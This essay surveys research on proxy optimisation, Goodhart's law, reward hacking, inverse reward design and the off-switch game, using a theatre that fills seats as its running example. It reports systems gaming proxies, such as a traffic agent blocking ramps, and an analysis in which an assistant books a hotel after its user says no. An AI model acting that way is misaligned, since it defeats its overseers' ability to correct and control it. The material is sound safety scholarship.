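Tenenbaum imagines buying shoes in the second shop he visits. A friend points out that Toronto has dozens more shoe shops, that one of them very probably sells a nicer pair for less, and that there is still time to return these. He replies that the shoes are good enough and keeps them. Keeping them seems perfectly rational, even though he accepts what his friend says.

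A maximiser can easily explain why a shopper settles for shoes that are good enough. More shopping would mean missing coffee with a friend and talking to more sales clerks, so he accepts less in shoes to do as well as he can overall. Tenenbaum accepts that this explains many cases, and gives an example that any simpler defence of satisficing has to address. It may be reasonable to sell your house for $150,000 even when you expect that waiting would bring a better offer. But if a buyer offers you a choice between $150,000 and $160,000, it would be irrational to take the lower amount when everything else is equal. If being good enough were sufficient to justify accepting $150,000, it would justify accepting it in both cases.

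Satisficing can save effort, and it can also help when preferences have gaps. The manager can stop at A without believing that it is at least as good as B, because she has no ranking that would give her a reason to continue. A maximiser who gives up completeness can also accept her stopping at A.

Tenenbaum thinks satisficing is sometimes more than this. His example is Mary, who wants to run a marathon but also loves to sing. At any moment she would rather sing for one more second than start training, and one second makes no noticeable difference to her chances. But if she always chooses to sing, she will never be fit to run, and she prefers running the marathon to any amount of singing. So her choices taken together are irrational, although we can't point to a moment when she chose irrationally. It must therefore be rationally permissible for her to train even when she would most prefer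 to sing at that moment.

Someone who sings and is training for a marathon can aim to do enough of each, given that she also does the other. She can't aim to sing as much as the marathon allows, because there is no greatest amount, or at least none she could ever identify. Tenenbaum concludes that satisficing is the correct rule for agents with ends like these, even if they have unlimited time and computing power.

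A maximiser might reply that every missed training session slightly lowers Mary's chance of finishing, and that expected utility theory can weigh tiny chances. This is a good reply if there is a definite fact about whether she finishes, but it works less well when success is vaguely defined. Giving a tribute band one more Saturday won't stop the theatre from serving the town, but giving it every Saturday would, and there may be no particular Saturday on which the theatre stops doing so. The manager's requirement of at least two plays a season about the town is one way to deal with this, though it doesn't come from calculating that two is the best number.

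Tenenbaum accepts that Mary's preferences are not transitive. A defender of the axioms can object that this is a defect in her preferences and that Tenenbaum has designed a rule to accommodate it. Tenenbaum thinks nearly all our ends are like Mary's, so he replies that the defender needs to explain why having them is irrational. That seems a fair demand, because a standard that made it irrational to bake a cake or run a theatre would be of little use.

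"Good enough" needs a standard, but it need not come from a further end. Part of the standard usually comes from the end itself. Someone building a house to live in has reason to prefer bricks to papier mâché, while a builder who wants only a profit may not care how well the house is insulated. The rest comes from the agent's other ends. Tenenbaum's rough rule is to choose an option that achieves one end acceptably and doesn't prevent you from achieving the others acceptably. Mary can follow this rule without assuming that singing and running both serve some higher purpose.

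The theatre could tell its system to stop once it had filled 380 seats. That might free some evenings, but the system has no other ends to use them for, and its objective gives no reason to set the limit at 380 rather than 300. Someone who knew what the seats were for would have to choose the number.

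## When maximising a proxy makes things worse

Unless someone gives the theatre's system a stopping point, such as 380 full seats, it will keep sacrificing things it doesn't count to fill more seats. Computer scientists and philosophers have modelled this process mathematically to work out when it leaves things worse than before.

### What happens to whatever the proxy omits

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, describe the state of the world as a list of numbers, one for each feature that people care about. Their model has four parts:

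- *Lower bounds*: each feature has a minimum below which it can't fall.
- *A cost limit*: raising any feature costs something, and the total cost of a state can't exceed a fixed budget.
- *True utility*: this rises whenever one feature rises and the others stay the same.
- *The proxy*: this rises with each feature it includes, but it omits at least one.

A system then changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as the budget allows. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if this process settles on a final state, every feature the proxy leaves out is at its minimum in that state.

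To prove this, suppose the theatre's system has filled as many seats as it can, but the plays are still slightly better than the worst possible plays. The system could then make the plays slightly worse, which would free some money without changing the seat count, and spend that money on filling one more seat. So it had not filled as many seats as it could, which contradicts the assumption. The same argument works for every other omitted feature. The system ends up with bad plays without aiming at them, because it chooses whatever costs least.

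The proof depends heavily on the model's assumption that worse plays always free resources for filling seats. In a real theatre, good plays may bring people in, so cutting quality would empty seats and the proof would fail. That would be like Grietzer's case, where good work is also the best way to get more of what you want. The theatre also has only 400 seats, and once they are full the system gains nothing by making the plays worse. The theorem applies best where the proxy has no upper limit and the omitted features compete with it for money, time or space.

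### Seats and quality

Neth works through an example with two features. In his version they are happiness and beauty, but we can take them to be seats filled (*x*) and the quality of the plays (*y*), each on a scale that starts at 0. True utility is *x* + *y*, and the theatre can afford any state in which

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20.

Each further point of either feature therefore takes twice the resources of the one before. The best state is about (3.32, 3.32), with a total of 6.64. A system that maximises seats alone ends at about (4.25, 0), with a total of 4.25.

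Suppose the theatre starts at (3, 3), and the system spends the unused budget before it touches quality. It then passes through these states:

| | Seats (*x*) | Quality (*y*) | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Budget used up | 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| Quality down by 1 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Quality down by 2 | 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| End | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

At first, pursuing the proxy brings the theatre close to its best state. After that, each extra bit of seating lowers quality by more than the last. In the final step, quality falls by a whole point while seats gain only 0.08 of a point.

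A theatre that starts at (2, 2), with a total of 4, also ends at 4.25, a slight gain. It might pass through (4, 2) on the way, where the total is 6, and stopping the system there would give a much better result. But if the system cut quality from the first day, the total could rise slowly from 4 to 4.25 without ever reaching 6. Both paths are consistent with the theorem, which covers only where the process ends.

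Neth suggests two ways to measure the damage. *Ideal proxy loss* is the value of the best state minus the value of the state the proxy leads to, here about 2.4. *Actual proxy loss* is the value of the starting state minus the value of the state the proxy leads to, which is 1.75 from (3, 3) and −0.25, a gain, from (2, 2). It would be worth the theatre giving up as much as 2.4 in value to find out exactly what it cares about and pursue that instead, even if it gains from the proxy.

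### The compactness condition

Driving omitted features to their minimum does no harm if those features matter little. Suppose a theatre's seats and quality cost the same per point, the budget allows 5 points in total, and each point of quality is worth two points of seats. Maximising quality alone would then also maximise true utility.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore looked for a condition that guarantees harm. Their condition, which Neth calls *Compactness*, requires that for every level of true utility, the set of states that reach it and fit the budget, ignoring the lower bounds, is closed and bounded. Roughly, if you go far enough in any direction, you either exceed the budget or fall below that level of utility. They prove that, under this condition, maximising the proxy will push true utility below any given level, provided that an omitted feature can fall far enough. In the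 seats example, if quality could fall to −10 instead of 0, the system would lower it to −10. The theatre would gain another 0.07 of a point in seats, and its total would be about −5.7.

Neth objects that the condition is too weak in one way and too strong in another. It is too weak because it guarantees harm only if the lower bounds are low enough. The seats example satisfies Compactness, yet the theatre that started at (2, 2) ended up better off because quality couldn't fall below 0.

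Compactness is too strong a condition because it excludes every utility function that has a floor, and there may well be a limit to how bad things can get. Suppose we replace each total *x* + *y* with 1/(1 + e^(−(x + y))), which always lies between 0 and 1. Every comparison between states stays the same, so the system still drives quality to 0, and (3, 3) is still better than where it ends. But Compactness now fails, because every feasible state has a utility above 0, including states where quality is minus a million. A condition that stops holding when we change only the numbers assigned to the same ranking can't explain the harm.

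### Diagnosing the failure without a final good

Neth proposes two other conditions. One of them, *Minimal Balance*, holds if at least one omitted feature is above its minimum in every best feasible state. Maximising the proxy drives every omitted feature to its minimum, so it can't lead to a best state when the condition holds.

*Actual Balance* holds if some omitted feature is currently above its minimum and every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present state. Maximising the proxy must then eventually leave things worse than they are now. The theatre at (3, 3) meets this condition because no state with zero quality has a total above 4.25, but the theatre at (2, 2) does not.

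These conditions require much less than a utility function. Minimal Balance needs only a fact about which states are best, and the rest can go unranked. Actual Balance needs an ordering of states, but Neth points out that the ordering can be incomplete. The manager still can't rank the programme of new plays against the programme that tours the villages. But she may be sure that this year's season is better than any season of the worst possible plays, even one that fills the house. If she is right, and the model's other assumptions hold, she can conclude without specifying a final good or a formula that maximising seats will eventually harm what she cares about.

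She does need to know that something the proxy omits matters, and an agent with an unexplained proxy can't know that. Actual Balance also depends on the present being reasonably good. Neth thinks the world is usually "at least somewhat well-rounded", and he compares features to people bargaining over a budget, where a good agreement would leave something for those the proxy doesn't represent. This gives more reason for caution in a theatre that works fairly well than in one that already shows terrible plays to very few people.

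### Broad and narrow utility functions

According to decision theory, we should maximise utility, but someone has to specify the utility function. Neth thinks this creates a dilemma. A *broad* utility function depends on many features of the world, so it could plausibly capture what we value, but nobody can write it down. A *narrow* one depends on a few features, such as money, so we can write it down and use it, but it is a proxy and will eventually fail. He concludes that procedures that always maximise some function, including cost-benefit analysis and effective altruists' use of metrics to compare charities, are often self-defeating in the long run.

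The problem with narrow functions arises only if somebody keeps maximising them. A council avoids it by using a cost-benefit analysis once, to choose between two bridge sites that people had already found acceptable. Neth accepts that proxies can improve things in the short run. His argument is strongest against handing a fixed function to an agent that will pursue it without limit.

### Changing the target or stopping

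One remedy is to change the proxy as circumstances change. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define a feature's *sensitivity* as how much true utility rises per extra unit of budget spent on it. At (4, 2), money spent on quality raises true utility four times as much as money spent on seats, so the theatre should tell its system to pursue quality until the two sensitivities are equal, which happens at the best state, (3.32, 3.32).

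Under certain assumptions, people who keep choosing the most sensitive features as targets can provably make steady gains. The system must change the world slowly enough for people to react, and it must not waste resources. A wasteful system might destroy much of the quality for a tiny gain in seats, and the only way to guarantee no loss from it is to switch it off immediately.

Another remedy is to forbid the system from changing anything the proxy omits. Starting from (3, 3), a system that had to keep quality at 3 would stop at a total of 6.58, very close to the best total. If people combine both remedies, always targeting the most and least sensitive features and holding the rest constant, the process eventually reaches the best state.

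Neth objects that nobody can follow these instructions without measuring every feature and knowing how much each contributes to true utility. People use proxies because they can't do that. It is also hard to see how anyone could tell a system to hold an unmeasured feature constant. Watching several proxies at once helps, but they may all omit the same feature.

Neth also considers a more modest policy, which he calls "chill optimization". People choose the best proxy they can, watch whether things are getting better or worse overall, and if things get worse, stop and look for a better proxy. The manager could do this, since it requires only a rough idea of whether things are improving. It doesn't guarantee any improvement, because things might get worse from the start, but it limits the damage.

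It can be hard to tell even whether pursuing the proxy is making things better or worse. The harm may be delayed, as when writers stop sending scripts two years after the theatre drops new plays. The cause may also be unclear, since a factory closure might have made the town gloomier. People must also still be able to switch the system off, which Neth doubts we can take for granted with AI. All these remedies rely on people to notice the problem, unlike designs in which the system is uncertain about its objective.

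### Proxies that merely go along with the purpose

In the seats example, the proxy is part of what matters. In other cases we don't value the proxy itself and use it only because it tends to accompany something we do value. Neth points out that the theorem about omitted features covers some of these cases too, because its proof doesn't require true utility to depend on the proxy. If the theatre cared only about quality but maximised seats, quality would still fall to its minimum.

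This doesn't explain every way in which a correlation can break down. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four variants of Goodhart's law, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) defines in a sentence each. They can all occur in a theatre:

- *Regressional*: the proxy reflects the purpose plus other things, so choosing the highest scores also selects for the other things. If the manager books the touring play that sold best elsewhere, she will tend to get a good play that was also lucky with the weather.
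- *Extremal*: the relation holds in the usual range but not beyond it. Between 200 and 280 people a night, fuller houses may go with better plays. At 390 they may go with tribute bands and almost free tickets.
- *Causal*: raising the proxy doesn't raise the purpose, because the proxy doesn't cause it. Good plays cause both full houses and lively arguments in the bar afterwards, but giving away tickets won't start an argument about a dull play.
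- *Adversarial*: somebody manipulates the proxy. A booking agent who learns that the system rebooks any act with a full house might buy a hundred tickets to his own band's first night.

The same failure can appear in language models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example in which being informative tends to make an answer both longer and better. A reward model might learn to score answers by their length, and training on its scores would then produce longer answers that are no better.

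The variants need different remedies. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems in the theory of agents, suggests that the regressional kind is the easiest to deal with. A basketball team that picks players by height alone can expect a bit less of the tallest ones than their height suggests. The extremal kind is harder to anticipate, because all past evidence comes from the range in which the proxy worked. An experiment can reveal a causal error. For instance, the theatre could give away tickets for a month and listen in the bar. But an experiment may not reveal an adversarial error, because the booking agent has no reason to cheat until bookings depend on the result.

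### How extreme the errors are

Suppose a play's ticket sales are the sum of its quality and luck, which are independent, normally distributed and equally variable. A play whose sales are 10 points above average will, on average, be 5 points above average in quality. The manager should expect the top seller's quality to be less exceptional than its sales, but she should still book it.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this kind of case benign. As the manager raises the sales figure she requires, the expected quality of the plays that pass keeps rising. But among those plays, the correlation between sales and quality shrinks towards zero, so she can learn less and less from sales about which play is better. They show that this remains true when quality and luck are correlated, provided that quality varies more than luck.

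But when luck is occasionally enormous, as when a video of one performance spreads across the world, the plays with the highest sales owe them mostly to luck. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) examines errors that follow a power law, under which extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution. If the errors have a thicker tail than the goal, the proxy and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scores.

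Thinner tails can sometimes be worse than thicker ones. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which large errors occur mostly when the goal is low, as if bad plays were the most likely to attract a freak audience. Selecting hard on the proxy then drives the expected goal to its minimum, and does so faster when the error's tail is thinner. Doubling the cutoff reduces the expected goal to about a quarter when the tail exponent is 3, and to about a sixteenth when it is 5, which means fewer extreme errors. This is one artificial case, but it shows that we need to know how the errors are related to the goal as well as how large they can get.

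### When two objectives can never come apart

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) investigates whether a proxy can be safe however hard a system pursues it. A *policy* is a rule for what to do in each situation. A proxy and a true reward are *hackable* if switching from one policy to another can raise the proxy while lowering the true reward, and *unhackable* otherwise.

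In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values each clean room at 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because no set of rooms scores higher on the proxy and lower for the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner values more. The proxy can safely omit rooms here only if their combined value to the owner is no greater than that of any single room it rewards.

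Even the safe proxy fails once the robot can act at random. Suppose the robot can toss a coin to decide whether to clean the attic, and do nothing else. This option scores 0.5 on average on the proxy, while cleaning the kitchen scores 0 because the proxy omits the kitchen. The owner values the coin toss at 0.5 and cleaning the kitchen at 1, so the option that is worse for the owner now scores higher on the proxy.

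Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens very generally. If a system can choose any policy, including random ones, an unhackable proxy must either rank all policies exactly as the true reward does or give them all the same score. This is because average reward is a weighted sum of how often the system does each thing, so each reward function has a single direction in which it rises fastest. If two reward functions have different directions, some step raises one and lowers the other, and a system that can mix its actions freely can take that step. Considering only policies that score well on the proxy doesn't avoid the problem.

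Useful unhackable proxies do exist for a finite list of policies, but *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the original theorem by adding the condition that the policies must not all lie on one line. If the theatre could choose only how many evenings to move from new plays to tribute bands, its options would form a line. Any proxy of this kind must rise steadily along the line, fall steadily or stay flat, so it ranks the options exactly as the true reward does, ranks them in reverse or ranks them all equally. The same paper finds a similar impossibility for systems that plan using an imperfect model of the world, where a finite list of policies gives no comparable guarantee.

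In these results, a proxy is "hackable" if some change could raise it while lowering the true reward, even though training might never make that change. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that this definition is conservative. Their theorem means we can't be certain that a simplified reward is safe, but it doesn't establish how often one will do harm.

### Stopping before the turn

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, use similar geometry to explain why pursuing a proxy often helps at first and then harms. Suppose you want to go north but your compass makes you walk north-east. In an open field, you still make progress northwards. Then you reach a wall and follow it in whichever direction still takes you partly north-east. If the wall runs east and slightly south, that direction takes you further from where you want to be. The walls represent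 the limits on what a learning system can do.

Progress on the proxy slows each time the system meets a new constraint, and this slowing can serve as a warning. Suppose we know that the true reward's direction is within an angle *θ* of the proxy's direction. Karwowski and colleagues prove that true reward can't fall as long as each step raises the proxy by at least sin *θ* times as much as an equally long step straight along the proxy's direction would. If *θ* is 30 degrees, the system should stop when its progress falls below half the full rate. It is then moving at more than 60 degrees to the proxy's direction, so it could be moving at more than 90 degrees to the true reward's direction, which would lower true reward.

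This rule works well in the seats example. Seats alone and seats plus quality are 45 degrees apart, so the system should stop when its rate of progress falls below about 71 per cent of the full rate. Starting from (3, 3), it reaches the budget limit at (3.58, 3). From there it would have to give up 1.5 points of quality for each point of seats, and its rate would fall to about 55 per cent, so it stops with a total of 6.58. But if the manager wrongly believed that the angle was at most 5 degrees, the rule would let the system continue until the total was about 4.9.

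Karwowski and colleagues simulated many small worlds with randomly generated rewards. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of 30,400 cases. That figure depends on how they generated the worlds, so it isn't an estimate for real systems. The stopping rule prevented the fall every time, but it also lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the world, because it stops as soon as any true reward within the angle might fall.

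Karwowski and colleagues found that harm was less likely when the angle was small, but a small error can still do great harm. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) examines proxies that give a small reward for something useful only as a means. Suppose the theatre's proxy gives 100 points for a great new production and 3 points for each week of full houses. A great production requires closing for 50 weeks of rehearsal, so pursuing it earns about 2 points a week. Staying open and filling the house with tribute bands earns 3, so the system never rehearses. The proxy includes everything the theatre cares about, but it fails because it gives a means a small value of its own, which the system can collect for ever.

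### Staying close to what people already do

People usually choose a proxy because it works for the behaviour they have seen. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) builds this into its definition of a hackable proxy. The definition starts with a *base policy*, such as the way people drive now, and requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward in the situations that this policy produces. The proxy is hackable if maximising it can lead to less true reward than the base policy earns. Like Actual Balance, this definition compares the result with how things are now.

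One of their examples is a traffic simulation in which a few self-driving cars influence the flow of traffic among human drivers. The purpose is to shorten journeys, and average speed is a sensible proxy because faster traffic means shorter journeys when people drive normally. But a system that maximised average speed learned to block the ramps onto the motorway. Traffic on the motorway then moved freely, while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. Human drivers almost never block ramps, so their behaviour gave no sign that the proxy would fail in this way.

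Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower limit on how much true reward must change. Let *r* be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the base policy, and let *D* measure how far the new behaviour departs from the old. *D* grows quickly when the system often enters situations that were rare before. If we measure each gain in standard deviations under the base policy, then

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × D)) / r.

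Suppose *r* is 0.8 and the system raises the proxy by 1. If *D* is 1, the true reward must rise by at least 0.5. If *D* is 4, the true reward might fall, by up to 0.25. The same gain on the proxy is therefore better evidence of a gain in true reward when the system achieves it by familiar means. The theorem guarantees nothing if the system does something that never happened under the base policy, as when the theatre's system books a tribute band and the old manager never did.

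The theorem suggests rewarding the proxy while penalising departures from the base policy. In the traffic simulation, where scores closer to zero mean shorter journeys, the base policy scored −2,280. Maximising average speed alone scored −57,380, and adding the best penalty raised this to −1,150. The type of penalty matters because small changes in behaviour can add up to a very unfamiliar situation. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a system that gave slightly less insulin each time departed little from the base policy in any single decision, but it took the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore recommend penalising changes in both the situations the system reaches and its actions in them.

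*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that this definition of hacking is less strict than the one Skalse and colleagues use, which allows more encouraging results. The paper proves, under its own assumptions, that a proxy it has corrected with feedback isn't hackable in this sense. But the definition also makes the base policy the standard. If the base policy produces bad theatre, a system that does slightly better passes the test, and a penalty for unfamiliar behaviour will discourage both brilliant and disastrous seasons.

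### Speed, discovery and strategy

The manager would like to know how soon the seat target will start to do damage. She can't work this out from the theorem about omitted features, because it describes only the final state. Neth says that working out the speed requires further assumptions about how the system gets there. The results on stopping and on familiar behaviour give warnings along the way, but only to someone who already knows roughly how far the proxy departs from the purpose. An organisation with an unexplained proxy has little basis for estimating that gap.

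The models also treat true utility as fixed from the start. The manager found out that she cared about introducing children to theatre only when a draft of her purpose threatened the Christmas show. People could similarly learn what they had left out by seeing the results as a system pursues a proxy. Neth's conditions leave some room for this, since they require little of her values, but the models don't represent her learning.

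Most of these models also leave out anyone who responds to the target. Majka and El-Mhamdi set adversaries aside, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* warns that its results may stop holding once AI systems are capable enough to manipulate their proxies. In the models, a theatre's ticket sales may be high by luck, but not because someone bought a hundred tickets to mislead the theatre. Yet in the £M3 case behind Goodhart's law, banks and their customers helped to widen the gap between the proxy and its purpose by responding to new rules. A model that treats that gap as a fixed error leaves out the effect of their response.

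## Treating the stated objective as evidence of its purpose

If the manager told a new assistant to fill the seats, the assistant would probably not pay people to sit in them. She would assume that the manager had ordinary audiences in mind, and that the instruction didn't show what the manager would think of a paid one. The theorems about proxy failure describe a system that treats its target as final. Some computer scientists want systems to behave more like the assistant, treating the target as evidence of what somebody wanted and staying unsure about cases the evidence doesn't cover.

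### Inverse reward design

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, assume that an engineer chooses a reward function because it would produce good behaviour in the situations she has in mind. The system infers her purpose from that choice. The better the reward function would serve a given purpose in those situations, the more likely it is that she had that purpose.

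In the model, the probability that a person with a given purpose chooses a given proxy is proportional to e^(β*V*). *V* is how well the resulting behaviour would serve her purpose in the situations she pictured, and β is how good the system assumes she is at choosing proxies.

Suppose the manager could have said "fill the seats" or "raise takings", and the system considers three purposes. In the theatre she pictures, everyone in a seat has come to see the play. With β set to 1, the system reasons as follows:

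| Possible purpose | *V* of "fill the seats" | *V* of "raise takings" | Chance she says "fill the seats" | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People see plays | 5 | 3 | 88% | 40% | 70% |
| Seats are occupied | 5 | 3 | 88% | 10% | 18% |
| The theatre makes money | 3 | 5 | 12% | 50% | 12% |

Her instruction is good evidence that she isn't mainly after money. But it doesn't help distinguish the first two purposes, which would have led to the same behaviour in the theatre she pictured, so their odds stay at 4 to 1. If the system later rules out money, it will give those two purposes probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2.

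### A robot and some lava

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot. Its designer wants it to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass, and she writes a reward with a map of dirt and grass in mind. The test maps also contain lava, which covers 5 per cent of the ground. A robot that takes the reward literally may drive straight through it. A robot using the method infers that any value for lava would have produced the same behaviour on the original map, so it cannot learn lava's value from the designer's reward. It then picks the route that does best under the worst reward function that remains plausible, which keeps it out of the lava. The method also helped when the robot had no lava detector, but it did less well when the reward depended on a classifier that could mistake lava for something else.

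The robot plans for the worst case because, if it can't learn more about the reward, maximising the average over possible rewards is the same as treating the average reward as certain. But a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid a giant pot of gold, just as a theatre run this way would never have staged its first play about the mining disaster.

The method also depends on which purposes the system considers. If its list contains only plays seen, seats occupied and money, no evidence will lead it to infer that the theatre's purpose includes commemorating the town's dead. The model also treats a designer's mistakes as random, but a manager may forget the same things every time.

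### When a question is worth its cost

The system could also ask the manager what the purpose is. Suppose it can hire people to sit in the seats without watching. Hiring them is worth −10 if the purpose is for people to see plays, and +10 if the purpose is occupancy itself. Ordinary marketing is worth 4 either way, and asking subtracts 1 from the value of whatever the system then does.

| Option | People see plays (0.8) | Occupancy itself (0.2) | Expected value |
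|---|---|---|---|
| Hire sitters | −10 | 10 | −6 |
| Ordinary marketing | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Ask, then choose | 3 | 9 | 4.2 |

A literal maximiser hires the sitters because they fill seats. A system that is unsure of the purpose does best by asking. If the probability that the purpose is for people to see plays rises to 0.9, asking is worth only 3.6, so the system should proceed with the marketing.

If *p* is that probability, asking is worth 9 − 6*p*, and it is the best option when *p* is between about 7 and 83 per cent. Above that range, the system does something harmless without asking. Below it, the system is confident enough that occupancy is the purpose to hire the sitters without asking, so uncertainty offers little protection when that confidence is mistaken.

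Planning for the worst case can also discourage questions. Asking could lead to a value as low as 3, while marketing is certain to give 4, so a strict worst-case planner would not ask. This is a difficulty for inverse reward design, because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect follow-up questions to the designer to be essential.

### The off-switch game

The same reasoning might give a system a motive to let people switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a game in which a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for a human to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's goal is to maximise the human's utility, but it doesn't know what that utility is.

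If the human allows exactly those actions that benefit her, the robot never does worse on average by waiting. It does strictly better if it thinks the action could be either good or bad for her. Her decision works like the manager's answer, except that the robot gives up nothing to get it. A robot certain of its objective would have no such reason to wait, and would do so only if it expected her to make no mistakes.

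People do make mistakes, of course. A driverless car taking a toddler to nursery shouldn't offer the child an off switch. When the robot's beliefs about an action's value follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to wait is

σ² × *S* − |μ| × *C*,

where *S* is how strongly the human's permission responds to the action's value, and *C* is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. Uncertainty and good human judgement strengthen the incentive, and confidence weakens it. Designers can't simply make the robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then be no use to anyone.

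### Why deference isn't guaranteed

Neth (2025) argues in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that this result needs assumptions that real systems may not meet. In an example he adapts from Russell, an assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is equally likely to be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, so booking at once is worth 40 on average. If Rob lets her decide, there is a 90 per cent chance that she approves the booking, which would then be worth 45 on average, so deferring is worth 40.5.

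If there is a probability ε that her answer is misleading, perhaps because the line is bad or because she is lying or deceiving herself about what she wants, then deferring is worth 40.5 − 41ε. This is less than 40 once ε exceeds about 1.2 per cent. At 2 per cent, Rob would do better to book the hotel even after hearing her say no. There is about an 84 per cent chance that she means it, but Rob expects to lose only 5 if she does and to gain 45 if she doesn't. So an agent can be willing to hear what people want and still overrule them.

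That may be sensible if Rob's initial beliefs are sensible. But the design was meant to spare people from having to specify the right objective, and Neth suggests that specifying the right initial beliefs is presumably just as hard.

The theatre example suggests that this is a little too pessimistic. The system asks whenever it starts with a probability between 7 and 83 per cent, so it can have badly wrong beliefs and still ask. That range narrows as answers become less reliable, but even if one answer in five were wrong, it would still run from about 18 to 50 per cent. A fixed objective has no comparable margin for error. But Neth disputes the claim that deference can be guaranteed. He imagines a system that is confident in a plan to stop climate change which would also turn the sky orange for ever. Deferring most of the time wouldn't help if it went ahead with that plan.

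Neth also doubts that AI agents will always want to learn what people prefer. The theorem that free information never makes a decision worse on average assumes an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs correctly. Exact updating is computationally intractable, and an agent that sees any chance of updating badly can rationally refuse free information. An agent that gives extra weight to bad outcomes may also refuse, because the information might mislead it. Assumptions strong enough to guarantee that an agent will want to learn may therefore exclude many real agents, and weaker assumptions that cover more of them prove little. Neth leaves open whether something in between would work.

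Deference can fail even when the human is perfectly rational, if each side knows something the other doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) describes a user who wants an AI system to delete some files. She knows whether her operating system is old or new, and the AI knows which version its code is for. On the old version, the right code gives her a payoff of 3, and the wrong code crashes her computer, for a payoff of -5. If the AI always asked, a user with the old version would always refuse, even when the code would work, because both kinds of code are equally likely and she can't tell which one the AI has. The AI can therefore serve her better by sometimes running code without asking.

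Uncertainty can still be useful. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the human's rationality is limited, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain, although uncertainty alone isn't enough in that model.

### Agents that ask

Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) apply the theatre's calculation to language models in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*. They value a question by how much the answer should improve the final result. If somebody wants a picture of a family at breakfast for a furniture catalogue, asking about the table is more useful than asking about the food. They removed some of the details from image descriptions and trained an assistant to recover them by questioning a simulated user. In a study with 76 people and 456 sessions, the trained assistant helped people match a reference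 image more closely, with fewer questions and in less time.

Agents also have to notice that they need to ask. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 48 computer tasks, both in complete form and in versions where the goal, context or constraints were ambiguous or missing. Over 20,160 runs, unclear goals lowered the task completion rate by 57.2 percentage points, partly because some agents stopped to ask. Unclear constraints lowered it by only 2.1 points, but the share of runs that kept to the intended constraints fell by 73 points. Nobody answered the agents' questions, so the effect of answers was estimated from the same agents' results on the complete tasks. By that estimate, answers could help agents finish much of the uncompleted work but would leave most of the constraint violations in place.

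This is a problem for the theatre, because hiring sitters is much more like a broken constraint than an unfinished task. The system can complete its work, so nothing prompts it to ask. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) reports a simpler failure, in which agents that had lost the rule for sorting objects into boxes picked a box without asking for the rule.

Training can make agents better at judging when to ask for clarification. An agent trained with the method in *CLEAT* (2026) asked a question on 85.6 per cent of vague instructions. Across vague and complete instructions together, it judged correctly whether to ask about 84 per cent of the time. Other methods that asked about as often could be much worse at judging when to ask.

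In the image study and *AM-Bench*, though, the researchers started with a complete specification and hid part of it, so every question about the missing part had an answer. *Asking What Matters* (2026), on software tasks, treats what users can answer as an open question.

### Whether there is a purpose to find

The formal models make a similar assumption. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) supposes that the designer knows the true reward function "implicitly", and the off-switch game gives the human a utility function that she can't write down but approximately follows in her choices. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes a human who needs the robot's help because she can't identify better actions herself, but in its basic version of the game she still has a utility function, which the robot has to estimate.

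The theatre's manager only partly fits this picture. She may have known implicitly that she cared about the Christmas show before a draft threatened it, but she has no ranking of the new plays against the village tour. If the system asks her to choose, she may say "the tour" today and "the plays" next month. A system that assumes she has a complete ranking will treat the difference as error and may conclude that her answers are unreliable. In the off-switch game, a robot has less reason to defer to a human whose judgement it trusts less.

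Suppose the manager retires and a property company buys the theatre. The new directors keep the target because it was in the paperwork, and none of them has a view about what full seats are for. When the system asks, they say that seats are meant to be full. The directors haven't chosen occupancy as a final end, though the system could easily infer that they have and hire the sitters. They have only an unexplained proxy, and the system can't learn its purpose from their behaviour because they don't have one in mind.

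The system could look for the purpose elsewhere, such as in the retired manager's letters. The directors might also form a purpose because somebody asked, as the manager did when the trustee questioned her. But then asking helps create the purpose, and whoever asks can influence what it is. Neth warns that a proposal might change a person's preferences, and that an AI system might have an incentive to make those preferences easier to satisfy. Directors who had been persuaded that occupancy was enough would be much easier to satisfy.

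A planner can still be cautious when there is no purpose to infer. A worst-case planner would refuse to hire sitters because hiring them would be a bad choice under some purposes the directors might yet adopt. The planner doesn't need to know that any of these purposes is the real one, but somebody has to give it a range of possible purposes.

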